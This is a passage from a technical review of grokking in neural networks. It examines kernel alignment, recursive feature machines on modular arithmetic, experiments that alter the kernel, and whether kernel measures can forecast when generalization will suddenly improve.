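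The paper's text leaves out the factor of 2 that its formula for the growth of the weights implies. With s = 1, the loss falls at about t = 4.6 for σ = 0.01 and about t = 6.9 for σ = 0.001. The time the kernel needs to align doesn't depend on σ, so smaller initial weights leave more time between the kernel aligning and the loss falling.

This lead is real, but training alignment would fail the false-alarm test here. When 100 training inputs in 100 dimensions have equal length and are all at right angles to one another, any set of labels is a linear function of the inputs, even labels chosen by coin flips. The equations above use only the training labels, and the strength s is the same for any labels of ±1. Alignment on the training inputs therefore rises from 0.10 to 0.20 just as early for random labels, which leave nothing to generalize, as for meaningful ones. Cosine kernel distance also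 fails to distinguish the two cases, since it ends at 0.005 in both.

The effect also needs data that vary about equally in all directions. Otherwise, the first layer initially turns toward a distorted version of β and has to turn back while the loss is falling. Atanasov and colleagues tested this by whitening 1,000 CIFAR-10 images to different degrees. With less whitening, the alignment kept changing for longer after the loss had begun to fall.

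The mechanism behind silent alignment does not carry over to a grokking plateau. In silent alignment, large training errors rotate the kernel while the training loss is still high. On the plateau, the training errors are close to zero, so they can rotate the kernel only slowly, and weight decay may cause much of the rotation instead.

### A kernel machine that groks

Something closer to grokking happens in recursive feature machines, which have no hidden layers and don't use gradient descent. Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, trained them on modular arithmetic. The method uses a kernel with an adjustable matrix M, for example

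k(x, x′) = (xᵀMx′)²

and repeats two steps. It fits the training labels exactly by kernel regression. Then it computes how strongly the fitted function responds to changes in each part of the input, and uses the result to update M. More precisely, it takes the gradients of the outputs with respect to the input, averages their outer products over the training set, and sets M to the square root of this average. These are gradients with respect to inputs, not weights, so k is not a tangent kernel. However, M starts as the identity matrix, and (x · x′)² is also the form of the hidden layer's part of the initial tangent kernel in a very wide quadratic network.

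For arithmetic modulo 61, the training loss was zero at every iteration because each fit was exact. Test accuracy stayed near zero for the first several iterations and then climbed rapidly to 100%. Test loss didn't change during the first eight iterations. Mallinar and colleagues checked whether averaging over the 61 outputs was hiding progress, and found that the loss on the correct answer's output stayed flat too. During those iterations, M was steadily taking on the structure of the task. The artifact in the margin example can't explain why M changed before test performance did, because in that example the test loss falls from the start.

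In the final matrix for addition, the block of M that links the first number to the second is close to circulant, meaning that each row is the row above shifted by one place. An entry then depends only on the difference between two symbols. For the pairs (a, b) and (a′, b′), this block contributes

c(a − b′) + c(a′ − b)

to xᵀMx′, where c is the repeated row. If the two pairs have the same sum, then a − b′ equals a′ − b, so the two terms are equal. If the values of c are random numbers between 0 and 1, the square of this contribution averages 4/3 for pairs with the same sum and 7/6 for other pairs. The kernel has therefore learned to treat pairs with the same answer as more similar.

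In a recursive feature machine, only the feature matrix M changes from one iteration to the next, so the change in the kernel must cause the jump. Chou and colleagues attribute the delay in neural networks partly to a readout that favors the training examples while the features are still improving. A recursive feature machine refits its regression from scratch at every iteration, so an old readout can't cause the delay, yet the jump still comes late. Gradually improving features can therefore produce a sudden improvement on their own.

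The two measures that revealed the early progress would be hard to use as forecasts, though. One is the cosine similarity between the current feature matrix and the final one, which isn't available until the run ends. This similarity would rise to 1 even if the final matrix didn't generalize. The other, circulant deviation, is the variance along the block's wrapped diagonals divided by the block's squared norm. Researchers can compute it during training, but only if they already know that circulant structure solves the task. For multiplication, they must also reorder the symbols as powers of a fixed number before the structure is visible. And a block whose entries are all equal gets a perfect score, although it contains no information about the task. Mallinar and colleagues call such measures "a posteriori".

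They found a similar but shorter lead in networks with one hidden layer and a squaring activation. The measures improved for about 5 to 10 epochs while test loss was high and flat. The lead was not consistent across tasks. Circulant deviation improved early for multiplication and division but later for addition and subtraction. Apart from the role of zero, these tasks are almost the same for a network that receives arbitrary symbols. The difference may therefore be due to chance variation between runs, in which case a lead in one run would be weak evidence that the next run will show one.

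### Does the same value mean the same thing in two runs?

A threshold chosen on one set of runs works on others only if a given value of the measure marks a similar stage of learning in all of them. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* checks this with two-layer networks that learn to classify random clouds of points. It uses the networks' output scale as the known indicator of how much feature learning occurs.

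When Chou and colleagues repeated the experiment, both the tangent kernel's alignment and the relative change in the weights, ‖Wₜ − W₀‖/‖W₀‖, ranked the networks incorrectly later in training. A network that had learned more features could therefore have lower kernel alignment. The alignment of the hidden features did worse and in some cases got the order completely wrong.

Another experiment kept the output scale fixed and varied the dimension of the clouds, which affects how useful the features are before training begins. Ranking the networks by how well their hidden features aligned with the labels again gave the wrong order, so even comparing networks at their starting points can mislead.

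These were not grokking runs, and the "known" degree of feature learning is really a setting that should control it. Singh and colleagues' results suggest that the order could differ under another optimizer or learning-rate rule. But the comparison makes a universal alignment threshold implausible. Researchers would have to set a threshold for each task and architecture, and possibly for each output scale.

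Capacity ranks the networks correctly, but it doesn't necessarily forecast the jump any better. The paper proves that, in a very large two-layer network after one step of gradient descent, capacity rises with the learning rate and test accuracy is a strictly increasing function of capacity. In this setting, each quantity determines the other, so capacity can't change before accuracy does.

A threshold on the amount of change has a different weakness, because distance from initialization would reflect a network's starting point as well as its progress. Capacity showed a similar effect in the paper's experiments on recurrent networks, which process their input step by step and were trained from weight matrices of different ranks. Capacity rose more in networks with low-rank initial weights, but only because it started lower. All the networks ended with about the same capacity.

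### Changing the kernel on purpose

Much of the causal evidence for the lazy-to-rich hypothesis comes from experiments in which Kumar and colleagues changed the output scale α to lengthen or remove the grokking delay. But α affects much more than the kernel. In their polynomial task, networks with large α also ended with a higher test loss, so the runs differed in their final solutions as well as their timing.

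Kumar and colleagues divide the learning rate by α² so that the outputs begin to move at the same speed in every run. When weight decay is on, this correction also slows the decay by a factor of α², because each step shrinks the weights by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay parameter. By Kim's law, doubling α would then roughly quadruple the delay even if the kernel never changed. This objection doesn't apply to the polynomial sweep, which has no weight decay.

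In experiments on the polynomial task, lowering ε, the strength of the quadratic term in the activation, made the initial kernel suit the task less well and lengthened the delay. But ε also sets how fast the weights turn toward the target direction, so the delay would grow even if the initial alignment had no effect. Adding a small part of the final solution to the initial weights removed the early rise in test loss. This increases the kernel's alignment, but it also lowers the initial loss and starts the weights closer to the solution. In this model, the network's function determines its kernel, so no experiment could change the kernel without changing the function.

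Freezing the kernel is a more direct intervention. In the limit of very large α, the kernel stays at K₀, and final performance on the polynomial task is poor. The kernel therefore has to change for the network to generalize from so few examples, but this does not show when that change happens. To find out, one could take the kernel from a checkpoint on the plateau, fit the training labels by kernel regression and measure accuracy on the test inputs. High accuracy would mean that the kernel was already good enough and something else was holding the network back; otherwise, the kernel still had to change. Unlike label alignment, this experiment uses the similarities between training and test inputs. Atanasov and colleagues ran this kind of regression with kernels from the end of training. On whitened images, the final kernel closely reproduced the trained network's predictions, while the initial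 kernel did not.

Mallinar and colleagues came closer to transplanting a useful kernel. They multiplied the inputs by a matrix built from a random circulant block, then trained an ordinary network. For a very wide quadratic network, this changes the hidden layer's initial kernel from (x · x′)² to (xᵀBx′)², where B is the square of the matrix they applied. The kernel therefore has some of the structure of modular arithmetic from the first step. Trained on 17.5% of the pairs, networks with transformed inputs reached 100% test accuracy within several hundred epochs, with little delay, while networks with ordinary inputs did not reach it in 3,000 epochs.

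This is better evidence than a sweep of α because the architecture and output scale stay the same. The test is imperfect because the transformation also changes the size of the inputs, and therefore of the gradients. The test also varies only the starting kernel, so it shows that a suitable kernel is enough to remove most of the delay, but not that the delay in an ordinary run lasts until the kernel becomes suitable.

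Recursive feature machines allow a much cleaner intervention. When Mallinar and colleagues forced the relevant blocks of M to be circulant at each iteration, the machine grokked sooner. They also penalized the size of the input gradients in neural networks, and some networks that failed to generalize without regularization then grokked, as they did with weight decay. But the penalty acts on the total size of the gradients, so we can't tell from this result whether the shape of the kernel was responsible.

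Suppressing a change can also prevent grokking even if amplifying that change doesn't speed grokking up. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) studies the curvature of the loss around the path the weights take during training. In earlier experiments by the same author, most of the weights' movement lay along a single line. Blocking the part of the gradient at right angles to the path prevented grokking, but increasing the curvature did not make it happen sooner. If the kernel behaves the same way, freezing it would prevent the jump, but making it change faster might not bring the jump forward.

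### Forecasting runs that nobody has seen

A test of forecasting would choose the measure and threshold using one set of runs, then apply them unchanged to new ones. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) sets this standard for abilities that appear suddenly during training, including grokking. It makes a forecast for each run, with a range of likely times and a false-alarm rate, and includes a blind test with preregistered criteria. Its forecasts for grokking build on the timing of changes in the network's representations and on a clock based on the weight norm.

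The paper also tried an indicator based on a set of eigenvalues that required no labels, but it failed in a confirmation test. A gap opening in the tangent kernel's eigenvalues, such as the one Lin saw at the transition, could fail in the same way, because the evidence for it comes from only a few runs.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* also describes the limits of earlier forecasts. Notsawo and colleagues used early oscillations in the loss to predict whether a network would grok, but not when. Hennick and Corlouer derived spectral warning signs for four kinds of transition, but did not report how early the signs appeared, how often they gave false alarms or whether they outperformed simpler signals. Aoyama and Wilcox predicted when language models would form induction heads, components that continue a pattern seen earlier in the text. Their formula uses only training settings and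 data statistics, so it predicts the same time for every random seed.

Kernel measures would be most useful for explaining those differences between seeds. When runs differ in learning rate or weight decay, Kim's law already predicts much of the variation in the delay without a kernel. The delay is harder to predict when runs have identical settings but some grok early, some late and some not at all. Chou and colleagues' parity transformer, which grokked with only one of three seeds, would be a good first test. With enough additional seeds, one could check whether the kernel at the step when the model fits the training data predicts which runs will generalize and when, and whether it predicts this better than the test loss and weight norm at the same step.
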